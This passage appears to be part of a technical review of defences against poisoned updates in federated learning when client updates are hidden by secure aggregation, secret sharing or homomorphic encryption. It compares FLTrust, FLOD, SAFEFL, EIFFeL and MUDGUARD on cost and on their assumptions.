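*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-Domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents DFL-Dual, a defence designed for clients whose neighbours are mostly malicious. Each honest client assesses its neighbours using the distance between models and the distance between data. It then clusters them in two stages and excludes those it identifies as malicious. Using the distance between data could help separate attackers from honest clients with unusual data, since the two can look alike when only models are compared. Sun's team report that DFL-Dual outperforms existing defences for both server-based and decentralised training.

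### Why secure aggregation blocks the trust score

A server that can read a client's update may be able to work out the data used to train it. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that uses gradients to reconstruct training images pixel by pixel and text token by token. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each message looks random, but the random vectors cancel when the server adds all the messages.

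When encryption lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, it can't score each client's update. For example, if one client sends $(3, 4)$ and another sends $(-3, -4)$, the server sees only $(0, 0)$. It can compute the inner product of the sum with the root update, but that doesn't show which clients agreed with the root update and which opposed it.

FLTrust's global update is one sum divided by another, $\sum TS_i\, \bar g_i$ over $\sum TS_i$. If the server published the root update, clients could compute their own scores and rescaled updates, and secure aggregation could add them up. But a malicious client would claim a perfect score, so the system needs a way to check or compute the scores without revealing the updates. EIFFeL, a 2022 system that Wang and colleagues describe, does this by expressing a rule such as FLTrust as a circuit of additions and multiplications and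 adding up only the updates that pass.

### Computing FLTrust on hidden updates

Another approach is to divide each update between two or more servers that do not exchange what they receive. This is called secret sharing, and it is a method of secure multiparty computation. Suppose there are two servers, a client's update is $(3, 4)$, and the root update, which both servers have, is $(2, 0)$.

1. The client sends $(10, -7)$ to one server and $(-7, 11)$ to the other. The two shares add up to the update, but neither reveals it. (Real systems use much larger random numbers.)
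2. Each server multiplies its share by the root update. They get 20 and −14, which add up to the correct inner product, 6. This step needs no communication.
3. The servers compute the update's squared length, 25. This is harder, because squaring a sum produces cross terms such as $10 \times (-7)$, which combine numbers from both servers. They must run a joint protocol for these products.
4. They divide 6 by the product of the two lengths, $5 \times 2$, to get the cosine, 0.6, and set negative values to zero. Throughout, the score stays split between them.
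5. They multiply the update by its hidden weight, add up the results for all clients, and reveal only the final global update.

Division and square roots are especially slow in this setting, and Yuhang et al. (2022) designed *FLVoogd* to avoid both. FLTrust needs these operations only once or twice per client, but steps 3 and 5 require secret multiplications for every parameter of every update.

The clients could do some of this work by scaling their updates to length 1 before sharing them. The servers would then only have to check the length, which requires no square root. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) moves a different normalisation step to the clients for the same reason. However, that system isn't a defence against poisoning, and a defence would have to verify what the clients had done.

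Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute directly on encrypted numbers. With the simpler additive kind, the server can only add them and multiply them by numbers it knows. It can therefore compute the inner product of an encrypted update and a known root update. To compute the encrypted update's length, it needs a more powerful and slower form of encryption, or help from another party.

FLOD, a 2021 system for hidden updates and a malicious majority of clients, simplifies the comparison by using only the signs of the parameters. A vector of $d$ signs always has length $\sqrt d$, so the servers don't have to compute it. If $h$ of the signs differ from those of the root update, the cosine between the two sign vectors is $1 - 2h/d$, and counting the differences takes little computation. The comparison is coarser, however. In the straight-line example, the update $(0.6, -0.3)$ had a cosine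 of 0.53 with the root update $(0.65, 0.4)$, but one of the two signs differs, so the sign vectors have a cosine of zero.

### What the privacy costs

SAFEFL is a 2023 framework for running robust aggregation rules under secure computation. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (2025), the SAFEFL paper found that FLTrust was the best suited to secure computation of the rules it covered. One likely reason is that FLTrust needs only one comparison with zero per client, whereas the median requires sorting the clients' values for every parameter.

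FLTrust is still slow. In the same 2025 study, 50 rounds took 13.99 hours with FLTrust and 4.049 hours with FedAvg, both under the fastest of the four protocols tested. FLTrust also needed about 14 times as many communications (3,019,221 versus 216,266). In the sketch experiment, where the server could read the updates, the two rules took almost the same time. At FLTrust's rate of about 17 minutes per round, the 2,000 rounds that Cao's team used for MNIST would take more than three weeks, though the models and hardware differ.

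Wang and colleagues compare their system, MUDGUARD, with four earlier ones. One of these, FLAME, groups similar updates and treats the smallest group as malicious.

| | Hides updates | Allows a malicious majority of clients | Allows malicious servers | Needs clean server data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno++ | no | yes | no | yes |
| FLTrust | no | yes | no | yes |
| FLAME | yes | no | no | no |
| EIFFeL | yes | no | no | no |
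| MUDGUARD | yes | yes | yes, a minority | no |

The table makes the earlier work look more limited than it was. EIFFeL does need clean data if it runs FLTrust. The comparison also omits FLOD and FLTrust under secure computation, both of which hide updates without relying on an honest majority of clients. MUDGUARD's clearer advantage is that it needs no root data and still works if some servers cheat.

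MUDGUARD's servers group the hidden updates by similarity, average each group separately, and return each average only to the members of that group. They never decide which group is honest, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply. Like LiD-FL, the system produces several models instead of one. The defense works only if honest and malicious updates fall into different groups. An honest client with unusual data may be separated from the other honest clients and lose most of the benefit of cooperating. If the rest of its group are attackers, they can subtract their own updates from the group's average and recover the client's update.

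In Wang's experiments, accuracy averaged about 0.8% below that of unprotected training without an attack, and backdoors succeeded at most 5% of the time. For an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, each round took 48 seconds and 5,909 MB of communication, compared with 24 seconds and 758 MB for ordinary federated learning.

Hiding updates also affects who can hold the root data. The outside auditor in *FL-OA* has to see every update. *SLVR* (2025) instead lets servers check secret-shared updates against the private data of several clients. The company would then need no root dataset of its own, and the clients would not have to reveal their data. But some of those clients may be malicious and may supply poisoned data for the check.
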